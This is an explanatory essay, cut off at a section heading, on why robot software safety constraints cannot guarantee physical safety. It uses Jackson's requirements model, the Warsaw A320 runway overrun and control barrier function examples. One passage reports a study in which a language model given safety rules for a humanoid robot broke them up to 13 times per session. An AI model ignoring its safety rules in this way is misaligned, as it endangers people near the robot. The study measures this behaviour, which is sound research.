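# How physical failures can defeat a robot's software safety constraints

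## How a robot's software limits its behaviour

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves. Its movements can hurt people and break things, so engineers write software safety constraints, which are rules meant to prevent harm by forbidding or altering commands. A common constraint limits an arm's speed whenever a person stands within a set distance of it. Each constraint serves a requirement, which is a condition that people want to be true in the world, such as "no one is struck".

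Software constraints restrict a robot's commands, but the requirements are about what happens to people, floors and furniture. Parts wear out, sensors give wrong readings, loads slip and robots bump into each other, and any of these can injure someone even though the software issued no forbidden command. The software can therefore meet its specification (the description of what it must do at its inputs and outputs) while the robot fails to meet the requirement.

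### From command to physical effect

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of an imaginary household robot named Tony. Tony must carry a hot drink past a person or a dog without spilling any on them.

The delivery starts with sensor readings. Cameras record the room and the person in it, and encoders in Tony's joints measure each joint's angle. Software combines the readings into an estimated state in which, for example, the person is 1.5 metres ahead, the cup is upright in the gripper and the hallway is clear. This estimate may not match the facts. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models.

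A planner uses the estimated state to choose a route and speed, such as a curve to the person's left at half a metre per second. A safety check then compares the plan, or the next small part of it, with the constraints. It can let the command through, slow it down or block it. A safety filter is software that checks each proposed command in this way and changes any that would break a constraint. A controller turns the allowed command into motor commands, such as a current for each wheel and joint. The motors then move the robot, but its wheels may slip and the coffee may spill on the person. The sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats.

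Software is involved in every step up to the motor command. The resulting motion and its effect on a person depend on bearings, flooring and liquid, and the software can detect that motion and effect only through the next sensor readings. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere, but whose gripper closes without securing the cup. A closed gripper does not confirm a grasp, so software that logs "cup held" as soon as the gripper shuts is recording the intended result rather than anything a sensor observed.

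### The forms a constraint takes

Many of the numbers in these rules come from standards. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which in early 2025 received its first major revision since 2011 (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025). The robot chapter in the Technical Manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites the older edition but is still a clear account of the basic functions. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots for homes and care, and its second edition was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026.

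Speed limits are the simplest constraints. OSHA gives 250 millimetres per second as the maximum speed when a worker programs a robot from within its reach, which is slow enough for the worker to avoid dangerous contact. The planner can apply a speed limit when it times a motion, and a separate function can monitor the speed during the motion. OSHA advises using such a monitor wherever a speed limit serves a safety purpose.

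If a robot may touch people, its safe speed depends on which part of the body it could hit and how much of the robot's mass would contribute to the impact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of contact-safety constraints, compares speed limits calculated from a constant ISO value for the robot's mass with limits calculated from the arm's effective mass in its current posture. The constant value generally gives lower speeds. A robot that cannot track people reliably has to use fixed, conservative limits because its software cannot tell which part of the body it might hit.

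Force limits act later than any other constraint because they allow contact and cap how hard the robot may press. In one arrangement that OSHA describes, torque sensors in all the joints send readings to safety logic that slows or stops the robot. By then the robot is already touching someone, so the limit works by changing the next motor command.

Software enforces forbidden zones by checking the robot's plan before it moves. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) wrote five rules for a humanoid robot at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute. One rule rejects any move that would take the robot outside a space ten metres long, ten metres wide and two metres high.

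Their rules also include required separation. With a person closer than 1 metre the robot may use at most 30% of its full speed, and closer than 0.5 metres it must halt. Engineers often write such a rule as a function. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), which concerns caregiving robots, has

h(x) = dist(robot, human) − d_min

where x is the current state of the robot, the person and the objects around them, and d_min is the minimum distance. The state counts as safe as long as h(x) ≥ 0. For a task with a knife d_min is 0.1, presumably in metres. A person 0.3 metres away then gives h = 0.2, and a person 0.05 metres away gives h = −0.05, a violation. The safety check has only the estimated state to compute h from. If the estimate puts the person 20 centimetres further off than they are, h comes out 0.2 too high, and nothing in the formula reveals the mistake. The same system has soft constraints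 too, such as not blocking someone's view of the television, which the robot may relax when safety demands it.

Rules in ordinary language enter at the top of the chain, where software interprets a request and makes a plan. No sensor directly measures whether a robot is following a rule such as "Do not hand the tool blade-first", an example from Bajrami and colleagues, so a model has to translate the words into a condition that later steps can check. *From Words to Safety* (2025) does this for robot navigation, with rules about avoiding zones, keeping a buffer around objects and moving more slowly. A rival filter that used only geometry very rarely complied with such rules. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) includes temperature limits, which require the robot to judge temperature from visual signs such as steam or frost, though a hot drink in a lidded cup may show neither.

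How reliably a robot follows a rule also depends on which piece of software holds it. Bajrami and colleagues put their five rules in the instructions to language models, which then chose robot actions in 40 scripted sessions of 100 commands each, with synthetic sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. These models are small and now dated, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, ordinary deterministic code can easily enforce a numeric threshold, and the researchers favour using it for thresholds and reserving language models for rules that depend on context.

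### Hazard, harm, fault, failure and safe state

Safety engineers use "harm" to mean injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, according to *harm* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A scalded hand and a ruined carpet are both harm. The IEC's *hazard* entry defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. An open cup of hot coffee above someone's lap is a hazard even if it never tips.

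A fault is a defect in a component, such as a worn brake. A failure is the event in which a component or system stops doing what it should, such as the moment the brake lets an arm drop. Sources differ on which comes first. Electropedia's entry *failure* (2015) defines a failure as an event that results in a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) reverses the order, so that a fault causes an error, meaning an incorrect state inside the system, and the error may lead to a failure. The two accounts are compatible if each term is applied to a specific part. If a spring in the brake snaps, the spring has failed and the brake now has a fault. If the arm drops a week later, the arm has failed. Until then, the fault can lie dormant and unnoticed.

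A safe state is a condition the robot can enter after a failure without causing harm. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, cited in FAME's *Safe state* (2025), calls for an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". For Tony, a safe state could be having the cup on a table and the wheels stopped. Standing still with the cup in the air is safe only while the arm motors have power and the controller keeps running. The IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* entry, from the drilling industry, notes that some safe states exist only under continuous control.

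### Four ways to spill the same drink

Suppose the coffee ends up on the person's sleeve. The cause could be a physical failure, such as a worn bearing in Tony's wrist that makes the joint sag and the cup tip, even though the code and the goal were sound. Avižienis and colleagues class this kind of wear as a natural fault, one that arises without human participation. OSHA says that the operating programs of factory robots do not account for the cumulative failure of mechanical parts.

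A programming error could also make the cup spill on the person's sleeve. If someone enters the cup's tilt limit as 10, meaning degrees, but the code expects radians, the limit becomes about 573 degrees and never takes effect.

A failure can also come from a bad goal. The hardware works and the code matches its specification, but the design team asked for the fastest possible delivery and did not mention spills, so Tony takes the corner at full speed. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault and note that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

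The remaining history is an attack, in which an intruder takes over the controller and tips the cup on purpose.

The sleeve gets equally wet whether the cause is a coding error, a worn bearing or an intruder, but the remedies have little in common. The categories can overlap. If a technician skipped the inspection that would have caught the worn bearing, that omission is also a cause. Whether something is an attack depends on its purpose rather than its physical mechanism. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to get around its security. A broken cooling fan might produce similar errors, but it would not be an attack. Attacks are a separate subject with their own defences, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity requirements, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*.

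### A passed check and a safe result

Tsai and colleagues break Tony's delivery into six elements. The task objective is to deliver the drink. The intended safety requirement is not to spill it on a person or animal. The implemented representation is whatever encodes that requirement in the robot, such as a tilt limit and a minimum distance. The supporting evidence is the observations and history about the drink, the route and anyone nearby. The fifth element is the action the software selects or permits, and the sixth is the physical outcome, which is what happens when Tony moves.

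A safety check compares an action with the software's representation of a requirement, using the evidence available at that moment. It doesn't test the action against the requirement itself or the outcome. A robot carrying a drink can therefore pass the check and still spill the drink on somebody. The rule may cover people but omit dogs, or the observation behind the approval may be out of date. Even if the rule and the evidence are both right, the robot may not move as predicted because the floor has less grip than expected.

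The paper argues from thought experiments and reports no new trials, but it cites one measured case. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds under a controller that did not model the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. These figures come from a single trajectory with a fixed arm, so they are weak evidence about a robot on wheels. Still, a constraint that required only a quick stop would have allowed the run in which the water spilled.

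Tsai and colleagues still credit existing methods with real protection as long as their models hold. Their own argument assumes that faulty task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that Tony still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. Physical failures can make the second assumption false. If a wheel motor seizes, the software can pick the right manoeuvre, but the robot cannot carry it out. It has lost control authority, the ability of its actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) to deliver the motion the software needs.

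Three kinds of physical event can make the outcome of a permitted command unsafe. The first is malfunction, in which part of the robot stops working or works wrongly. OSHA warns that this can cause unexpected movement or a change of speed, even in robots with safety functions that monitor both. The second is debris, meaning anything that breaks off, spills or falls, including a workpiece that flies out of a failed gripper. The third is contact between machines. The working areas of two robots can overlap, and a person servicing one robot can be within reach of the other.

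## Why a robot can obey its specification and still cause harm

The British software engineer Michael Jackson worked out how a specification connects to the requirement it serves in computer-controlled systems generally. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, a programmed computer, from its environment, the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. A lift's environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers.

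A machine and its environment interact only through events and states that they share. In a lift, for example, switching on the motor is a shared event because it happens in the program and in the motor switch at once. The height of the lift car is not shared, so the program cannot set it directly and gets information about it only from sensors in the shaft.

In Jackson's notation, R is the requirement, such as "the car stops level with the floor", and S is the specification, such as "when the floor sensor comes on, switch the motor off". To get from S to R, an engineer also needs E, a description of how the environment behaves whatever the program does. Jackson calls E an environment assertion. "Environment assumption" is a plainer name, because E can turn out to be false. He writes the relation as

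E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment.

Jackson requires that programmers be able to satisfy S using only logic and the properties of the computer. Each part of S must therefore take one of two forms: "whenever c is true, cause e within a set time" or "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The computer must be able to work out c from past signals, and e must be an event it controls. Software safety constraints usually take the second form, as in "whenever the measured distance to a person is under 0.5 metres, do not send a speed above zero". "Do not strike anyone" cannot be part of S, because the computer directly controls motor signals, not collisions.

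### A worn brake in a lift

Jackson's lift has a sensor at each floor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. If the program switches the motor off while the car is rising, the car rises another 8 inches and stops. Both facts are part of E. The program sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and then switches the motor off.

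A rising car trips the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor. The motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches, and it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If R requires the car to stop within half an inch of the floor, R follows from E and S.

Now suppose that the brake wears and the car rises 14 inches after the motor goes off. It stops 5.75 inches above the floor, and the doors open onto a step that nobody expects. S is still true, because the program cut the motor when the sensor came on. A programmer who checks the log will find that the command was correct and on time. But R is false, and so is E, because E includes the statement that the car rises a further 8 inches. Jackson's deduction is still valid, but one of its premises no longer holds.

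A false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. With slightly less wear, the car might rise 8.5 inches and stop a quarter inch above the floor, which still satisfies R. The passengers are safe in that case, but E and S don't explain why, and further wear could put them at risk.

### Sensing, actuation and surroundings

E combines all the assumptions the program relies on. *Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) separates them using what engineers call the four-variable model. The variables are m, the quantities people want the system to measure; i, the values in the computer's input registers; o, the values in its output registers; and c, the quantities people want the system to control. Each variable represents a whole history of values over time, and four relations connect the variables.

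| Relation | What it describes | In the lift | A physical event that makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN | how the world sets the inputs | the sensor is on from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above | the sensor's bracket slips down the shaft |
| OUT | how the outputs act on the world | the car halts 8 inches after the motor goes off | the brake wears |
| NAT | what nature and existing equipment allow | the car can move only vertically in its shaft | a guide rail breaks |
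| SOF | how the software turns inputs into outputs | the motor goes off when the sensor comes on | none outside the computer |

A fifth relation, REQ, contains the results that people will accept. The software is acceptable if, for every m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". An implication with a false left-hand side counts as true. As Parnas and Madey point out, any software behaviour is therefore acceptable whenever IN, OUT or NAT is false. Their reasoning is that a device has broken, and nobody can require the software to meet the system's requirements in that condition.

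We can use the model to sort physical failures by the assumption they break. IN fails when a sensor reading no longer matches the world, as when rain caused false readings on Amazon delivery drones before they crashed. Jackson gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room indicator showed that an open valve was shut. The indicator was only detecting whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. A robot makes the same mistake if it records "cup held" because its gripper has closed.

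OUT fails when a command no longer produces its usual motion, and NAT fails when the surroundings behave in a way the designers had ruled out. The two failures can look identical in the data the robot's computer receives. For example, a household robot may slide past its stopping point because a wheel has lost its tread, which a new tyre would fix, or because someone has spilled oil on the floor.

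### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The plane had a human crew, but a software constraint like those used in robots played a part in the accident, which investigators documented second by second.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift. Using spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the software blocks both until the aircraft is on the ground. The computer cannot measure "on the ground" directly, so the designers had to define it by sensor readings. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists the conditions. The spoilers would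 extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour). Reverse thrust was available only if both struts were compressed.

A storm front was crossing the airport. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. To counter the crosswind, the pilot banked 3.21 degrees, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the crew selected full reverse thrust, but nothing happened. The left strut did not register the ground until nine seconds after the first touch, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the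 runway. The spoilers and reversers then worked normally, but too little runway was left to stop. The aircraft crossed the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still holding up 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's roughly 59, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts took 12.6 tonnes, so there was enough weight to trip one switch but not two. Leyman calculates that even a level landing would have delayed the braking by about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers anyway, but the runway was under water and three of the four main tyres were badly worn, so the tyres aquaplaned, riding on a film of water, and did not spin up. The official text is inconsistent on whether the 72-knot condition also governed the wheel brakes,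 which started about four seconds after the left strut registered.

In the four-variable model, IN was false. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on a runway would either press down on both struts or spin its wheels. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's essay on Jackson's work, traces the accident to the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That explains why the wheel-speed condition was not met, but the struts stayed extended because the extra speed produced lift. The assumptions in NAT also held less well, since the wet surface gave the brakes very little grip once they did work.

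The Main Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the switches and struts behaved as their makers intended. Engineers call it a performance insufficiency when a part works as designed but its design is inadequate for the conditions it meets. An assumption can therefore fail even when the hardware has no fault.

The investigators named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause, and added that the design of the braking logic and gaps in the manual had affected those actions. The pilots had continued a landing that was too fast, too far down the runway and outside the tailwind limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. Leyman's calculations suggest that both the braking logic and the crew's decisions mattered. If contact of one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to start the braking, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would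 have stopped in 2,745 metres on his more cautious figure, 55 metres before the end of the runway. Keeping to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind would have cut that to 2,225 metres. He had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, so the 55-metre margin is too small to rely on.

The crew could not override the block on spoilers and reverse thrust. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a pilot who wrongly believes the plane has landed deploy the reversers in the air.

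### The argument in steps

The lift and the A320 are instances of one argument, which applies to any robot with software safety constraints.

1. Software controls only its outputs. It can send a motor a command to stop, but the stopping is up to the motor, the brake and the load.
2. Harm is a condition of the world. A burn, a fracture or a broken window exists whatever signals any computer has sent.
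3. Physical assumptions link the outputs to the harm. To conclude that a stop command will prevent a collision, an engineer has to assume something about the brake, the floor and the sensor that detected the person.
4. Events outside the software can make those assumptions false. Brakes wear and floors get wet without any change in the code.

It follows that no software constraint can guarantee a physical outcome on its own.

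The opening premise assumes that the software obeys its specification, though the hardware it runs on can fail. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes a faulty chip in an American early-warning system that put random digits into the count of incoming Soviet missiles. Jackson treats the computer as reliable for practical purposes, and the argument holds even if it is.

A specification could avoid the premise about harm by mentioning only signals, such as "the robot sends a stop command within 20 milliseconds". Software can almost guarantee that if the computer hardware works, but people want the command sent so that the robot will stop.

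The conclusion includes the words "on its own" because a correct constraint secures the outcome when E is true. Mathematical proofs about safety filters, including those that use barrier functions (functions like h(x) in the separation rule), also depend on E being true. In these proofs, E includes a model of the robot's motion.

### Better specifications, feedback and small probabilities

A critic might blame the lift's specification for not listing the faults. Parnas and Madey allow for this by suggesting extra "fail-soft" versions of the relations, in which a weaker OUT describes the broken device and a weaker REQ describes what people will settle for. For the lift, the weaker OUT could allow the car to overrun by up to 14 inches, and the weaker REQ could require only that the doors stay shut unless the car is level. A program could meet that requirement by rechecking the floor sensor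 after the car stops, assuming that the sensor goes off when the car is more than a quarter of an inch too high.

Engineers also have methods for finding the faults to list. In obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde helped to develop, they suppose that an assumption is false and work backwards to the events that could make it so. His example is a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator to leave. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake could release when the driver doesn't intend to leave. Once the designers know this, they can add a button or change the rule.

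In *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames*, Seater, Jackson and Gheyi report similar benefits from their work with a proton therapy centre in Boston. The engineers there had not volunteered enough information for a safety argument, and nobody had time to describe the entire system. Trying to build the argument exposed the assumptions it needed, and the researchers could then ask whether each was reasonable. They write that many failures come from unstated assumptions that are easy to correct once stated.

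The critic is right that listing more faults makes the lift safer in practice, but the lift still depends on E because each new rule brings its own assumptions. The improved lift relies on the floor sensor switching off and the door lock holding. If the sensor sticks in the "on" position, the doors open onto the step as before. Jackson doubts that such a list could ever be complete, since a general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Some faults, such as a brake that no longer grips at all, can be listed in the specification but leave the program with nothing useful to do.

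Feedback seems more promising because a robot that measures the results of its actions can correct an error even if nobody foresaw the cause. Smith gives the example of an industrial robot that builds an internal three-dimensional model of a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt, reaches for the assembly, and uses video or force sensors to test how well the model matched. He says that learning from action in this way requires adequate sensors, the ability to assess their readings, the resources to revise the model, and the opportunity to recover from small mistakes.

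Correcting a physical failure requires accurate feedback, enough time and working hardware, and any of these may be missing. At Three Mile Island, the operators' indicator light showed whether the valve's solenoid had current, not whether the valve was closed. At Warsaw, the pilot flying immediately noticed that the wheel brakes weren't working and asked his colleague to help, but the aircraft covered 755 metres in the nine seconds before the left landing-gear strut registered the touchdown. A lift program that detects an overshoot can try to bring the car back down, but it has to stop the car with the same worn brake.

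Feedback changes which assumptions matter most. A robot that measures its own slip doesn't need to know the friction of every floor in advance, so it depends less on NAT, which is a substantial gain. But it now depends constantly on IN for its measurements and on OUT for its corrections.

Another objection is that engineers never get certainty anyway, and a tiny probability of harm is guarantee enough. Often it is. The probability still has to come from somewhere, and most of it does not come from the software. Since R follows from E and S, R can fail only if E or S fails, so

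P(R fails) ≤ P(E fails) + P(S fails).

Suppose the lift's program violates its specification on one trip in a billion and the brake overruns on one trip in ten thousand (both numbers are invented). The upper limit on the probability of a bad stop is then 0.000100001 per trip. A perfect program would reduce that limit only to 0.0001. To lower it further, the owner needs evidence about brakes, such as wear tests and inspection records.

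Estimating P(E fails) is hard when the parts of E can fail together. The front at Warsaw produced the windshear that led the crew to fly faster, the tailwind that raised their speed over the ground, and the water on the runway. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of a fast approach, a strong tailwind and a flooded runway as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three occurring together. Van Lamsweerde notes that arguments from specifications to requirements become much more complicated when the requirement is a probability, and that engineers have little support for making such arguments.

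### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued over a very similar conclusion in the 1980s, though it may seem obvious that code alone can't hold up a lift. They were debating program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The practice is nearly as old as the modern computer. Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948, according to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*.

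Smith began his paper with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was reflecting off the rising moon. The officers assessing the threat thought an attack was unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

Smith argued that proving the warning system's program correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with a model of the world, and the designers' model had left out the moon's reflection. He added that no one had a theory of how models relate to the world. A proof can show that a system will raise the voltage on a certain wire by three volts, but not that it will launch a missile only when an attack is real, which is what people care about.

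In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. He wrote that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how a program will perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's target a "straw man". They wrote that researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that many papers had carefully described the limits of proof. They also objected that his reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied in the same pages that two leading figures, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had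 made such promises in work he had cited. He denied having called verification useless and said he objected to the belief that it could guarantee performance. He argued that conclusive proof does not apply to physical systems and that only inconclusive methods do.

Jackson's formula makes the disagreement look smaller. Mathematicians can prove that a program satisfies S, if the computer works as described, and that R follows from E and S, but only observation can show that E is true. The letter writers were right to defend the first kind of proof, because programming errors do hurt people. Jackson cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example of failures from straightforward errors of this kind. But by saying that nobody had promised more, the letter writers accepted the limit Smith had described. One of them, Nancy Leveson, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show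 only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes the column and places her view alongside Smith's and Jackson's.

Specialists mostly accept this conclusion, but they can still make the mistake in a particular design. The builders of the Thule station knew that the moon rises, and aircraft engineers know that runways get wet. It is harder to notice that a particular rule in the software depends on such a fact, and engineers who write E out are more likely to notice.

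### What it means to say that a robot broke its rule

Suppose a care robot has the rule "do not injure anyone" and a resident bruises a foot. "The robot broke its rule" could mean three things. The first is that the software issued a forbidden command, such as full speed with the resident half a metre away. The second is that the robot's body caused the injury even though every command was within limits, for example if a wheel bearing seized and the robot toppled onto the foot. The third is only that someone suffered an injury the rule was supposed to prevent, even if the resident kicked a bed frame while the robot was across the room.

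In Jackson's terms, a forbidden command makes the specification, S, false, and an injury makes the requirement, R, false. The claim about the robot's body is about what caused the injury, which neither S nor R covers. Either S or R can be false while the other is true. A robot may issue a forbidden speed command while its drive motor is unplugged and hurt nobody. With the worn lift brake, the software issued no forbidden command, yet the car's position could trip a passenger. At Warsaw, the software followed its rule exactly, which kept the spoilers down and the reversers shut while the aircraft used up the runway.

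Each meaning also requires different evidence. Complete command logs can show whether the software issued a forbidden command. To find out whether the robot's body caused an injury, someone has to examine the bearing, the floor and the foot. If a manufacturer reviews its command logs and announces a million hours without a rule violation, it has given evidence about S. A care home needs injury records to find out how many residents were hurt.

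## What a mathematical safety guarantee assumes

Proofs about safety filters depend on a model of the robot's motion, much as Jackson's deduction about the lift depended on its brake. The model consists of equations, so engineers can calculate how severe the consequences are when one of them is wrong.

### How a control barrier function works

The best-known proofs of this kind use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system never leaves a given region. The modern version starts with a model of the robot:

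ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The term f(x) gives the change without any command, and g(x) gives the effect of a command. For a wheeled robot rolling towards a wall, the state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. f describes the motion without braking, where d shrinks at the rate v and v stays the same. g describes how much braking reduces v.

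As in the separation rule for caregiving robots, the engineer then chooses a function h(x), and the states where it is zero or positive form the safe set. The filter permits a command only if

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under that command. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number.

When the robot is deep inside the safe set, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. As h shrinks, the maximum allowed rate of fall shrinks too. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. Since h changes smoothly, it could become negative only by falling through zero, which the condition rules out. If something forces the robot out of the set, −α(h) becomes positive and the filter permits only commands that make h rise. Ames and colleagues value this property because noise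 and modelling errors can push a real robot over the boundary, although the robot may have hit somebody by then.

Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the planner's original command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

### Stopping in 0.7 metres

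For a robot that has to stop before it reaches something, a suitable function is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2a)

where τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration they produce. The robot covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so h is the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 metres for the delay and 0.5 for the braking. The filter therefore accepts a distance of 0.7 metres as safe.

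If the robot brakes at b, the rate of change is ḣ = −v + b(τ + v/a), which at 2 m/s is −2 + 0.6b. Suppose γ is 1 per second and the planner commands a steady 2 m/s towards a wall. At 2.7 metres from the wall, h is 2, so the filter does nothing. At 1.7 metres it requires braking of about 1.7 m/s², and at 0.7 metres about 3.3 m/s². With γ = 4 per second, it would not intervene until 1.2 metres. The brakes can deliver all of these decelerations, so in the model the filter always has a permitted command available.

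Suppose a person steps out of a doorway 0.7 metres ahead and stands still. On a dry floor, the robot stops just short of them. A wet floor that halves the braking to 2 m/s² increases the stopping distance to 1.2 metres, but the software still uses a = 4 and computes h = 0, which counts as safe. The robot rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes act, leaving 0.5 metres to brake. The square of its final speed is 4 − 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, so it hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. If the robot weighs 50 kilograms, the impact energy is 50 joules, about the same as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from a metre.

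The filter commanded full braking as soon as it could. According to its model, h should then have risen at 0.4 metres per second, but on the wet floor it fell at 0.8. Driving more slowly would have weakened the impact but not prevented it. If a robot starts at the edge of this safe set and brakes half as hard as the model assumes, it always hits with half its original energy.

A gentler filter would help in some situations. If the robot approaches a wall from far away with γ = 1, it slows down so early that it never needs to brake at much more than 1 m/s², which the wet floor can supply. With γ = 4, the required braking peaks at about 2.3 m/s², which is more than the floor can supply. Kim (2026) describes the general trade-off in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*. A steep α lets the robot approach danger quickly but requires strong actuators for the late stop, while a shallow α can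 keep the robot from moving near obstacles even when moving would be safe. Neither helps with the person in the doorway, because h is already zero when the person appears.

### Five assumptions in the proof

The braking proof assumes a correct state, correct equations of motion, enough control authority, timely computation and a velocity that never jumps. The table shows what happens if one assumption is false and the others hold. In each case, the robot is travelling at 2 m/s and its software has just computed h = 0.

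| Assumption | How it fails | Speed at contact | Energy at contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state | a sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm | 0.9 m/s | 20 J |
| Correct equations of motion | the robot carries an extra 25 kg and its braking force stays the same | 1.2 m/s | 50 J |
| Enough control authority | a wet floor halves the braking | 1.4 m/s | 50 J |
| Timely computation | the delay is 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.3 m/s | 40 J |
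| No jumps in velocity | a knock from behind adds 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 66 J |

Real robots have failed in some of these ways. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, mention earlier experiments in which small sensing errors caused vehicles to cross the edges of narrow lanes. In tests with flying robots, delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions. Engineers usually added a buffer, but they had no theory for choosing its size.

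Kim criticises researchers most for neglecting the assumption of control authority. A function that is positive when a robot is clear of an obstacle is easy to write, but Kim calls it only a candidate. Calling it a valid barrier function requires showing that, in every state of the claimed safe set, at least one command within the actuators' real limits satisfies the condition. He imagines a vehicle touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The candidate "distance from the wall is at least zero" classifies this state as safe, though no brake could stop the vehicle in time. Including the stopping distance, as the braking example does, removes such states from the safe set.

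Kim also warns that a successful demonstration can prove very little. He calls a system passively safe if it stays in its safe set when the command is zero. Engineers often model a robot arm as though its joints reach any commanded speed instantly. In that model, zero speed always prevents a collision with a fixed object, so a simple geometric check would work as well as a barrier function. An arm with inertia keeps moving after the command goes to zero, so a result from the simplified model doesn't automatically apply to it.

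People's movement also changes h, without any command from the robot. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 metres in the 0.6 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the required distance rises from 0.7 to 1.6 metres. Even then, the guarantee is only that the robot will be standing still when the person reaches it, and it depends on nobody walking faster than 1.5 m/s.

Late computation is hard to correct because the filter can't change commands already on their way to the actuators. The proof in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) therefore has to assume that the robot stays safe until those commands have run out. The filter may also have nothing to send if one constraint requires a move to the left and another a move to the right, because no command satisfies both. The proof doesn't apply in that case.

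### Why a collision is different from a disturbance

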